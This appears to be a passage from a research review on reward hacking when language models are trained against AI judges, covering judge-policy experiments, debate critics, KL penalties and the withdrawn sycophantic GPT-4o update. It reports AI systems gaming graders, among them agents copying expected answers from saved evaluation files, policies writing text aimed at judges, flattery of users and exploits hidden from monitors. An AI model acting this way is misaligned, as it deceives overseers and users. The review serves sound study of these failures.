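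Many moral questions also have more than one acceptable answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference answer helps a judge if it is the only acceptable answer but does harm if it is one of many. In a test on summaries, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when given a reference, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. Gozel left subjective tasks out of a survey of judging software because committing to an answer in advance "has no clear meaning" for such tasks.

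In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that matched the model's most common answer. On two of three training sets, accuracy on new problems peaked about as high as it did with training on true answers. On the third, it rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned full reward. KL divergence from the original model rose sharply at the same point.

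Even without such a collapse, rewarding agreement reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, the right one 30 per cent and another wrong one 20 per cent, and that each answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it. The average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Only the most common answer earns more than this, so training makes it more frequent and the right answer rarer. Hwang and Hwang (2026) proved in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot move it ahead of a wrong majority.

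Having the judge commit to a rubric instead of an answer is more promising, because a rubric can accept many different answers, but Zhou leaves this to future work. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them, and all the judges were more accurate with a rubric.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on who writes its rubric. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested judges on pairs of responses that are hard to tell apart, where guessing gives 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 chose the better response 61.1 per cent of the time without a rubric and 60.3 per cent with one it had written before seeing the responses. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 59.0 per cent with its own rubrics and 83.1 per cent with rubrics written by people. On safety questions it scored 48.8 per cent with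 its own and 92.5 per cent with those written by people. Rubrics learned from about 37,000 recorded preferences did nearly as well overall as the human ones, at 82.8 per cent. The judge was the same in each case, so it had lacked outside information about which responses are better.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that cheap judges graded about as consistently with an official answer as with a full rubric. Without either, "grading turns back into answering" and the judge's own ability matters again. A model that writes its own rubric for approval on ideal reflection can include only considerations it already thinks of.

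Good criteria can also be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a strong verifier to check each response against a rubric. Frontier judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the same kind of judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

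## Experiments that vary the judge's capability

When a policy judges its own outputs, the judge is only as capable as the policy, so self-judging cannot show what a better judge would change. Researchers have begun to vary the two models separately, and they disagree about what makes a judge exploitable. Some think it depends on the capability gap, so even a modest judge holds up while it is more capable than the policy and fails once the policy overtakes it. Others think it depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, so even a weak policy will exploit a judge that often accepts wrong answers.

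Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, take the first view, writing that exploitation worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They also found that weakening a judge makes it fail sooner. But weakening a judge lowers both its discrimination and its capability relative to the policy, so this finding fits both views. Distinguishing the views requires judge-policy pairs with similar capability gaps but different judges.

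### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang designed the experiment on grade-school mathematics to vary the judge's capability. It paired policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of twelve pairings and 42 runs, all without a KL penalty. A program checked the policies' answers against an answer key that was not used in training.

Some judges accept many wrong answers from the start, so Wang measured how much worse each one became. If f₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training and f its current rate, then

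depth = (f − f₀)/(1 − f₀).

Depth is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. *Onset* is the training step when depth first reaches 0.3 and remains there for a second measurement. *Final depth* is the average depth over steps 101 to 150.

The closest experiment to a direct test of equal capability paired two 1.5-billion-parameter models, which solved 61 and 60.5 per cent of the held-out problems. The policy began exploiting the judge at step 17, after about 1,100 scored attempts. The judge accepted 55.5 per cent of wrong answers before training and 98 per cent during steps 101 to 150. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at step 40, 3.7 percentage points above its starting level, and fell to 43 per cent by step 150. Meanwhile, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 78 to 99 per cent. This run showed overoptimization, whereas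 accuracy stayed flat in Zhou's main runs.

The same policy did better when trained with more capable judges. In every row below, it started at 61 per cent accuracy. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80 per cent of right answers.

| Judge of the 1.5B policy | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Onset (step) | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
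|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.677 | 55.5% | 98% | 17 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.697 | 53.9% | 91% | 34 | 44% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.702 | 54.7% | 99% | 18 | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.808 | 35.9% | 78% | 22.5 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.873 | 21.8% | 54% | 45 | 61% |

Across all twelve pairings, final depth correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at only −0.30 with the capability gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The evidence on speed is weaker. Onset tended to come later when the AUC was higher, but Wang could not distinguish onset's correlation with either measure from zero.

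The two views predict opposite results for two of the pairings. On Wang's log-odds scale, the gap between the 3-billion Qwen judge and the 0.5-billion policy was 2.40, and the gap between the 7-billion Qwen judge and the 1.5-billion policy was 1.49. If the gap determined how long a judge lasted, the 3-billion judge should have lasted longer. Instead, it failed 2.6 times sooner, and its final depth was 0.82, compared with 0.41 for the 7-billion judge. In the runs where Wang recorded KL, the policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats at onset under the 3-billion judge and 13.5 to 15.8 nats under the 7-billion judge. Because reinforcement learning covers more KL than best-of-n for the same selection pressure, these distances do not show how large a best-of-n search either judge could withstand.

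This counts against the idea that a fixed lead over the policy is enough, but it does not show that the policy's ability is irrelevant. Wang's measure of the gap includes the judge's AUC. With only two policies, the two explanations make very similar predictions, and twelve pairings could not formally separate them. The policy's ability also affects AUC, which was lower on the larger policy's answers for all four judges paired with both policies.

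The results for the 0.6-billion-parameter judge also hint that a judge's size matters less than its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This judge had less than half the policy's parameters and solved slightly fewer problems (58.5 per cent), but its AUC was about the same as the matched judge's, and exploitation began at almost the same step. However, both judges ended up accepting nearly every answer, so exploitation could not go much deeper with one than with the other.

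### Judge families and the limits of AUC

Within each of the three model families that Wang tested at two or more sizes, the policy exploited larger judges less deeply. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that overoptimization changes smoothly with reward model size. Across families, judge size predicted the depth of exploitation poorly. Against the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, final depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion OLMo judge. These judges ended up accepting 47, 76 and 89 per cent of wrong answers, respectively.

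AUC on ordinary answers is a useful but incomplete guide to how a judge will fare. It ranked these three judges correctly, at 0.885, 0.842 and 0.829, but small differences in AUC went with large differences in outcome. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had almost the same AUC on this policy's answers, yet their final depths were 0.67 and 0.82. Wang also made predictions for three judges before training against them, and AUC ranked them correctly, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

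Policy size had no consistent effect when the judge was fixed. The larger policy took somewhat longer to exploit the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but with the 7-billion-parameter judge, the result depended on how deep the exploitation had to be to count as onset. Gao and colleagues also found little evidence that a larger policy puts more pressure on a reward model.

Most of the accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary schoolwork. In a sample of 220, the first error was a wrong solution plan in 127 cases, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. One answer correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored it 0.82 out of 1. Redoing the sum would have exposed the mistake, but Wang's judges had to answer yes or no immediately.

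### What the policies learned

To check whether the training recipe could improve these models at all, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their verdicts. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its accuracy under the better judges may have stayed flat for reasons unrelated to their verdicts.

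These accuracies come from *greedy* answers, which a model writes by choosing the most probable token each time. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers improved much more. After 50 training steps under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's sampled answers were right 23 percentage points more often, while its greedy answers showed no detectable gain. Training had mostly made the policy give its usual answer more consistently. Training against the answer key had the same effect early on.

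In 33 of the 42 runs, exploitation began before the accuracy of the training samples peaked, so a user who receives one random sample would still have benefited from further training. During that period, the policy's samples were becoming more accurate while the judge was getting worse at catching its mistakes. A developer who watched only the rising score could not have told these two changes apart.

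Wang's experiment used one kind of problem, one judging prompt and models of at most 8 billion parameters, with two to four runs per pairing. Zhou's results with judges that worked out the answer first suggest that letting Wang's judges reason could have changed the outcome.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) compared judges with and without reasoning on a broad mix of everyday instructions. They used the gold-evaluator design, and their gold evaluator was the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores, then trained three policies of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

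Every policy trained under a judge without reasoning eventually earned high scores from the judge and low ones from the gold evaluator. Larger judges generally delayed the decline in gold score and raised the peak before it. Policies overoptimized even under the largest judge, which had almost twice as many parameters as the largest policy. Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty to training under this judge, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold score declined similarly at each.

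Improving the judge's grading instructions did not prevent the decline either. The gold evaluator wrote a separate rubric for each instruction, which raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with it from 0.88 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), but the policies still exploited the judge.

An 8-billion-parameter policy trained under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to get high scores from much stronger judges by writing text aimed at the judge rather than at the user's request. The gold score rose throughout training, so reasoning judges seemed at first to solve the problem, but the gold evaluator had stopped measuring true value.

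This result counts against the view that a judge is safe as long as it is more capable than the policy. Both the gold evaluator and GPT-4.1 overrated the policy's answers. The gold evaluator was far more capable than the policy and affected its reward only through the scores used to train the smaller judge. GPT-4.1, which graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark, had no part in the training. The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, so a shorter experiment would have missed the exploit.

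Judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens on average led to higher gold scores than judges that reasoned for 43, but the gold scores cannot establish how much reasoning helps because some of the highest came from fooling the gold evaluator. The most cautious interpretation is that reasoning changes which of the judge's errors a policy exploits, and that agreement on ordinary responses does not predict the outcome. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold evaluator slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86), yet the gold score fell sharply with the 14-billion judge and rose sharply with the 4-billion one.

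*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also found, in creative writing, that more accurate judges did not always produce better policies. Its judges ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold evaluator. Judges that reasoned agreed with the gold evaluator more often than judges that only gave a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some half-trained reasoning judges were also better sources of reward than their later, more accurate versions.

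Increasing the judge's size helped substantially in that experiment even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which fits Wang's emphasis on the judge's own quality. The evidence calls for some caution because the two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned, and a follow-up with a different gold evaluator was inconclusive. The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the 2025 version of the paper, and the October 2026 version presents its main ranking more cautiously, as dependent on the gold evaluator.

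### Training a critic alongside the policy

A developer who cannot obtain a better judge may be able to give the existing one better information. In debate training, a second player looks for flaws in the policy's answer and reports them to the judge. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition mathematics. Each round ran as follows:

1. A solver writes a solution to the problem.
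2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short argument against it.
3. A frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

The solver and the critic were the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different prompts. Both roles contributed to its training, so the critic improved along with the solver. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 67 per cent of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

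Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without it and training on the answer key. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the truth, whereas that correlation declined steadily in the runs without a critic.

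The gain of 2.1 points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But even without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose several points above the judge's before declining, so a judge weaker than the policy can still improve it if training stops in time.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The solver exploited the weaker judge sooner, with or without a critic. When the solver could answer the criticism before the judge voted, accuracy declined more slowly and nearly matched what the ordinary judge had achieved with one round of criticism. The extra round had not helped the ordinary judge. Debate seems to help most when the judge cannot solve the problem itself and has to rely on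 the arguments.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it soon won almost every round, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

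Even with the limits, rewarding the critic for winning was not the same as rewarding it for being right. The critic came to object to nearly everything, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often invented errors under the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with the answer key, rewarding it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognize correct solutions when it acted as the judge. This suggests that convincing a weaker judge that an answer is wrong takes a different skill from recognizing the error.

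Debate addresses the worry that evaluators will fall behind, because the critic uses the policy's own ability to help the judge, so the judge does not have to match the policy. In mathematics, the critic can point to a step that the judge can check. In the moral case, a critic could point out that a survey does not exist, and a judge with access to a library could confirm it. But if the critic objects that an argument for lying to the patient gives too little weight to trust, the judge has to decide whether people would agree after ideal reflection, which is the question it was already unsure about. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in such areas.

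### Which of the judge's errors spread

A judge scores answers only to the training questions, and its effect on the policy's answers to other questions depends on the kind of error it makes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 runs with policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters and judges mostly of similar size. The policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

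A judge's errors about individual answers had little effect on new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, a sign that the policy had learned what that judge would accept. On new questions the difference was 3 points, because the policy had memorized particular wrong answers that happened to earn a reward.

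When a judge makes errors about a whole kind of question, their effects spread widely to other questions of that kind. One strict judge rejected answers even at a 0.96 probability of being right, and it rated most answers about the capitals of former states as uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly answered twelve such questions among its 750 training questions, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, the model refused to name 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known, though it still named the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions it had refused.

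To confirm the cause, they set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand, using a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. The share of refusals was 5 per cent when the grader accepted all twelve and 90 per cent when it rejected them all. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss as a single judge, because the judges shared the same uncertainty. The problem was not visible in the policy's overall accuracy or its rate of refusal.

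Llama-3.1-8B's results on one set of questions show what a stronger judge added. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and "I don't know" counts as 50.

| Source of reward | True score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80.7 | – |
| 9B judge, lenient | 81.7 | 0% |
| 9B judge, strict | 69.0 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 84.2 | 0% |
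| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| The policy's own majority answers | 82.9 | 11% |

When the 9-billion-parameter judge was lenient, it accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to admit ignorance, and when it was strict, the policy lost a category of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far more capable judge, avoided both problems. But its knowledge of the right answers corrected only about one in a hundred of the policy's answers to new questions, because a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives. A reward based on the policy's own majority answers, which Yue and Vance fixed before training, worked almost as well as the answer key in five of six settings. It did worse in the sixth, where the policy was too confident in its wrong answers.

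These runs used a KL penalty. Without it, between 22 and 94 per cent of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy halved in two runs with a lenient judge. The results may differ from those of Liu and colleagues because of the length of the runs and how open-ended the task was, since answers of a few words leave little room for elaborate exploits. Yue and Vance did not establish whether the same blind spots spread in longer writing.

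Another of their findings suggests that some of a judge's errors would carry over to new questions. When a judge favoured long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this. A habit can spread this way if the policy can apply it without knowing the question's answer. A moral judge that wrongly accepts one false claim about medicine may do damage only where that claim comes up. But a judge that gives credit for citing surveys would teach the policy to cite them everywhere, and one that marks down an unfamiliar style of moral argument could teach the policy to avoid it even where people would find it convincing on reflection.

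### Delay, a lower ceiling or immunity

The best-supported benefit of a more capable judge is that exploitation starts later. In Wang's experiment, raising the judge's AUC from 0.68 to 0.87 delayed exploitation from step 17 to step 45, and Liu and colleagues found the same tendency with larger judges on a very different task. The delay makes a given amount of training safer, but on moral questions developers can't use it to determine how much training is safe.

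A better judge may also limit how far exploitation goes. Wang's 7-billion Qwen judge ended up accepting 54 per cent of the 1.5-billion policy's wrong answers, rather than 98 per cent, and the policy's accuracy did not fall. But the policy did not improve either, although the answer key showed that it could have. The 54 per cent is an average over steps 101 to 150, and it might have risen with longer training. Exploitation of Wang's 3-billion Llama judge was still deepening after those steps, and Liu and colleagues, who trained for up to 1,200 steps, found that all of their judges without reasoning were eventually exploited.

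None of these experiments found a judge that was immune under sustained training with room for varied answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest, causing no detectable loss of former-state capitals, but those runs lasted only 120 steps, limited answers to a few words and kept the policy close to its starting point. The policy that won high marks from GPT-4.1 shows that a judge's large lead in general capability is not enough for immunity.

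Equal capability therefore protects a judge only to the extent that it helps the judge tell its peer's good answers from bad ones, and making both models stronger does not necessarily improve that ability. The frontier models that Zhang tested had lower AUCs on programs by models at their own level than Wang's matched judge had before training. Zhang's programs were unusually hard to tell apart because they had all passed a first set of tests, but selection creates a similar difficulty by removing the obvious mistakes first.

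## How much selection pressure is applied in practice

Developers' published settings show that they use a lot of search in reinforcement learning, where they only have to run it once, during training. In best-of-n, a larger n takes more compute every time a user asks a question, so it is plausible that real systems search too little to defeat their evaluators.

### Published training settings

Four reports from 2026 give enough detail to count how many attempts were scored. *RLPE* trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a larger one. *Sample What You Say* trained a model to make its random choices match the probabilities it states. *NebulaExp-8B* and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* describe the post-training of new language models.

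| Training run | Attempts per prompt | KL of best-of-n at that size (nats) | Steps | Scored attempts | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLPE* | 8 | 1.20 | 50 | 12,800 | 0 |
| *Sample What You Say* | 64 | 3.17 | 600 | 153,600 | 0.02 |
| *NebulaExp-8B* | 5 | 0.81 | about 300 | about 384,000 | above 0 |
| *Mellum2*, shorter run | 16 | 1.84 | 100 | 409,600 | 0 |
| *Mellum2*, longer run | 16 | 1.84 | 500 | 2,048,000 | 0 |

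The KL column gives the distance that best-of-n would cover if it returned the best attempt at each prompt. One training step usually moves the policy much less than this, but the steps accumulate, so the column is a guide to the size of each comparison, not the whole run. The NebulaExp total assumes that the final run kept the baseline's batch size and five attempts per prompt.

In Wang's most closely matched pair of policy and judge, exploitation began after about 1,100 scored attempts. The smallest run in the table had about twelve times as many attempts, and the largest had nearly 1,900 times as many. Even if the policy had never changed, an error with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have had an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the largest run, compared with 1.3 per cent in the smallest.

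Attempts in different runs are not directly comparable, because the learning rate determines how much the model changes at each step. *RLPE* used a learning rate thirty times the highest rate in *Mellum2*, but applied it only to a small set of added parameters. Most of the rewards in these runs came from programs that check results, so the table shows how much pressure developers apply but not how a language-model judge would perform under it.

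One comparison in *Mellum2* illustrates how strongly such a run can change a habit. To shorten the model's reasoning, the developers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Shorter answers explain part of the difference, since the rate per thousand characters fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to 0.21. The same pressure would act on a habit that a judge rewarded by mistake.

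### Weak or absent KL penalties

Many recipes omit the KL penalty. *RLPE* and *Mellum2* do, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) trained models on mathematics for 500 to 1,000 steps without it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) omitted the penalty when training models to fix bugs and to solve a number puzzle in code, but set its coefficient to 0.001 for story writing because Llama models did not train stably otherwise.

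*NebulaExp-8B* tested training with and without the KL penalty and concluded that the penalty was not a critical regularizer, although the final run kept it. That finding may not carry over to training against a judge, because *NebulaExp-8B* used problems with a measurable pass rate, and a reliable checker makes few errors for the penalty to guard against.

A KL penalty with a coefficient above zero can still let a policy move far from the reference policy. A policy does better than the reference on the penalized objective only if its KL is less than its gain in average proxy score divided by the coefficient β. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training raises the average by 0.3, and the penalty applies to the KL of whole responses. A coefficient of 0.02 then allows up to 15 nats, and a coefficient of 0.001 allows up to 300. Both exceed the roughly 10 nats at which true value typically began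 to fall in OpenAI's tasks. The policies in these runs may have stayed much closer to the reference, but a coefficient of 0.001 would not have kept them there. Even the strongest penalty that Liu and colleagues tried did not stop the decline in gold score.

*Spend Your Rollouts* limits each update instead, using a rule from DAPO, a 2025 recipe that also drops the KL penalty. The rule gives an update no further credit for raising a token's probability by more than 28 per cent or lowering it by more than 20 per cent. This keeps training stable from one update to the next, but it measures change from the most recent policy, not the original one. A token with a probability of one in a million would become the model's most likely choice after about 55 increases of 28 per cent.

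### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, uses a model's own judgments as a training reward. Its Kimi K2 model learned partly from programs that checked its answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that for subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of responses against rubrics. So the same model was both policy and evaluator in a production system.

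Moonshot also keeps updating the critic as training proceeds. On its Kimi product site, the company describes including checkable problems alongside the self-judged tasks and training the critic on the policy's latest answers to them. This lets the critic keep up with the policy to some extent, and the answer keys help correct some of its mistakes. However, they cannot directly correct how it judges stories, so if it overrates florid prose, training it to mark algebra more accurately may not fix that.

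*Kimi K2*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, lists other restraints. Training includes hand-picked examples so that the model does not forget them. Sampling becomes less random as training goes on, which leaves fewer unusual outputs for the critic to misjudge. A limit on the length of each response prevents a familiar exploit, in which the policy wins comparisons by writing more and more.

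K2's strong results on coding and agent benchmarks do not show whether the critic remained reliable under this pressure. In Zhou's experiments, the model's overly favorable judgments of its own work were detectable only with an answer key, which creative writing lacks.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Evidence of exploitation in real products comes mostly from developers who noticed it and chose to publish. These reports have no control group, since a company rarely retrains the same product with less search to see whether the problem goes away. They also omit exploits that nobody noticed. They can show that exploitation occurs in ordinary development, but not how often it occurs or how much selection pressure it takes.

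One of the best-documented cases is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models on a weighted mix of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

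A small change in the weights can reverse which answers training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than an honest one, while user feedback scores it 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts making flattery more common. OpenAI blames the mixture of rewards, not a longer search, so we can't use this case to estimate how much pressure is too much.

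The GPT-4o case is still close to the problem of predicting what people would approve of on ideal reflection, because part of the reward came from people. A thumbs-up records what a user approves of at that moment. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people giving the ratings may have been capable of recognizing flattery if they had thought about it for longer.

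The checks before release did not catch the problem either. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, an outside commentary, argues that user trials and thumbs ratings both favour sycophancy. If so, the trial had the same bias as the training signal, much as judges from different developers accepted the same convincing errors in Zhou's experiments.

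### Models that game their graders

A model may also try to game the grading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses one of the company's language models for cheating, overreach and specification gaming (following a task's literal wording while missing its purpose). Even if such attempts are rare at first, training makes them more common when they work and rarer when the grader catches them.

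Training could also hide exploitation. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training rewards either. The exploits that survive would be those hardest for monitors to detect, and they would be missing from published records.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is the most detailed field report. It covers several months of running systems that automatically rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In early tests, the agents being evaluated could open files, and their workspace contained saved results from earlier evaluations. The agents found the expected answer for each case in those results and copied it. On one set of contracts, they passed all 47 cases. When Wahi removed the files and the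 tools, the same system passed 68.1 per cent. Across six sets of cases, runs that used the exploit scored 100 per cent, and clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

Those agents needed very little selection pressure. A capable agent can look for a weakness within a single attempt, so the number of samples understates how much it has searched. A more capable judge would not have caught the copied answers, because they matched the answer key. A mistake in the test set exposed the exploit. The answer key for one case listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, and the agents had passed that case even though no honest analysis would give that answer.

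Another of Wahi's failures came from the software around the judge. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the system kept the version whose ratings came closest to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings in the required format, and the software silently recorded a 3 each time. Because the experts' ratings were closer to a constant 3 than to the judge's original ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the placeholder version. Only a human check revealed the mistake. The evaluator includes everything that helps produce the score, and comparing two models' abilities leaves most of it out.

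### Selection outside a single training run

A KL figure for one run also excludes selection between runs. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each involved new post-training, and often many small adjustments that OpenAI tested separately and then combined. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

If developers measure each round's KL only from the previous round's model, they can miss how far the policy has moved from the original. Suppose five rounds each make an error ten times as common, taking it from one in a million outputs to one in ten, and otherwise leave the relative probabilities of outputs unchanged. Each round's KL is below 0.15 nats, and the five add up to 0.16 nats. But the final policy's KL from the original is 1.06 nats, and it makes the error 100,000 times as often.

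Developers also choose among *checkpoints*, the versions of a model saved during training. *Mellum2* measured performance every 50 steps, or ten times over a run of 500. Choosing one of k checkpoints makes any output at most k times as likely as it would be from a checkpoint picked at random. This adds at most ln k nats of selection, or 2.3 for ten checkpoints. Choosing by an independent measure of quality can undo some exploitation, while choosing by the training judge's score adds to it. The added selection is small in nats but applies to every later answer. When OpenAI chose to release the April update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

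Prompt optimization can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In *RLPE*, each of the 12,800 attempts was a new prompt for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and the reward was that model's accuracy with that prompt. A KL divergence computed on the prompt writer would measure how much its prompts had changed, but not how much those prompts had changed gpt-oss-20b's answers.

Limiting the length of a prompt does not solve this. As Wahi points out, one added line can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do almost nothing. If a model cites a survey in one of every 10,000 moral answers, the four-word instruction "always cite a survey" could make it do so every time, a shift of at least 9.2 nats. An exploit in a shared prompt also carries over to every later question. But people can read a prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one,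 which is much harder to do with a model's parameters.

The evaluator itself may have been selected. Wahi tuned the code judge on 15 software directories until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80 per cent of the time. With the same instructions, the judge matched 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54. Human experts rated the original 15 and a model calibrated on their ratings rated the other 39, so the change in raters may explain part of the drop. But a developer who tries many judges and keeps the one that agrees best with a small set of labels should expect to overestimate its quality.

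### Brakes on exploitation

Stopping training early is the simplest of several methods developers use that could stop exploitation before it goes far. *NebulaExp-8B* stopped training when the reward levelled off, at about 300 steps. Waiting for the reward to level off saves computation but is a poor defence against overoptimization, because the reward can keep rising after accuracy has peaked. In Wang's matched pairing, the judge went on accepting more answers after that point. *Spend Your Rollouts* trained its larger models for only 500 steps because longer training became unstable, so some runs may stop before exploitation goes far for reasons unrelated to the evaluator.

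An exploited evaluator may also stop applying selection pressure. Many of these algorithms learn from differences between the scores of a group of attempts, so they learn nothing when a judge gives every attempt full marks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoRS* that the scores of fixed evaluators can bunch together in this way as training goes on. The policy then stops getting worse, but training doesn't correct the habits it has already learned.

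*EvoRS* therefore revises the evaluator every five training steps. A designer model examines the policy's recent outputs and their scores, looks for a fault in the scoring, and proposes several repairs. EvoRS tests the repairs on the same outputs and adopts the best one, or keeps the current evaluator if none is better. In one example, responses contained unsupported statistics. Adding a criterion about evidence could still leave their scores high, but a separate deduction for unsupported claims penalized them more reliably. A developer could penalize invented surveys the same way.

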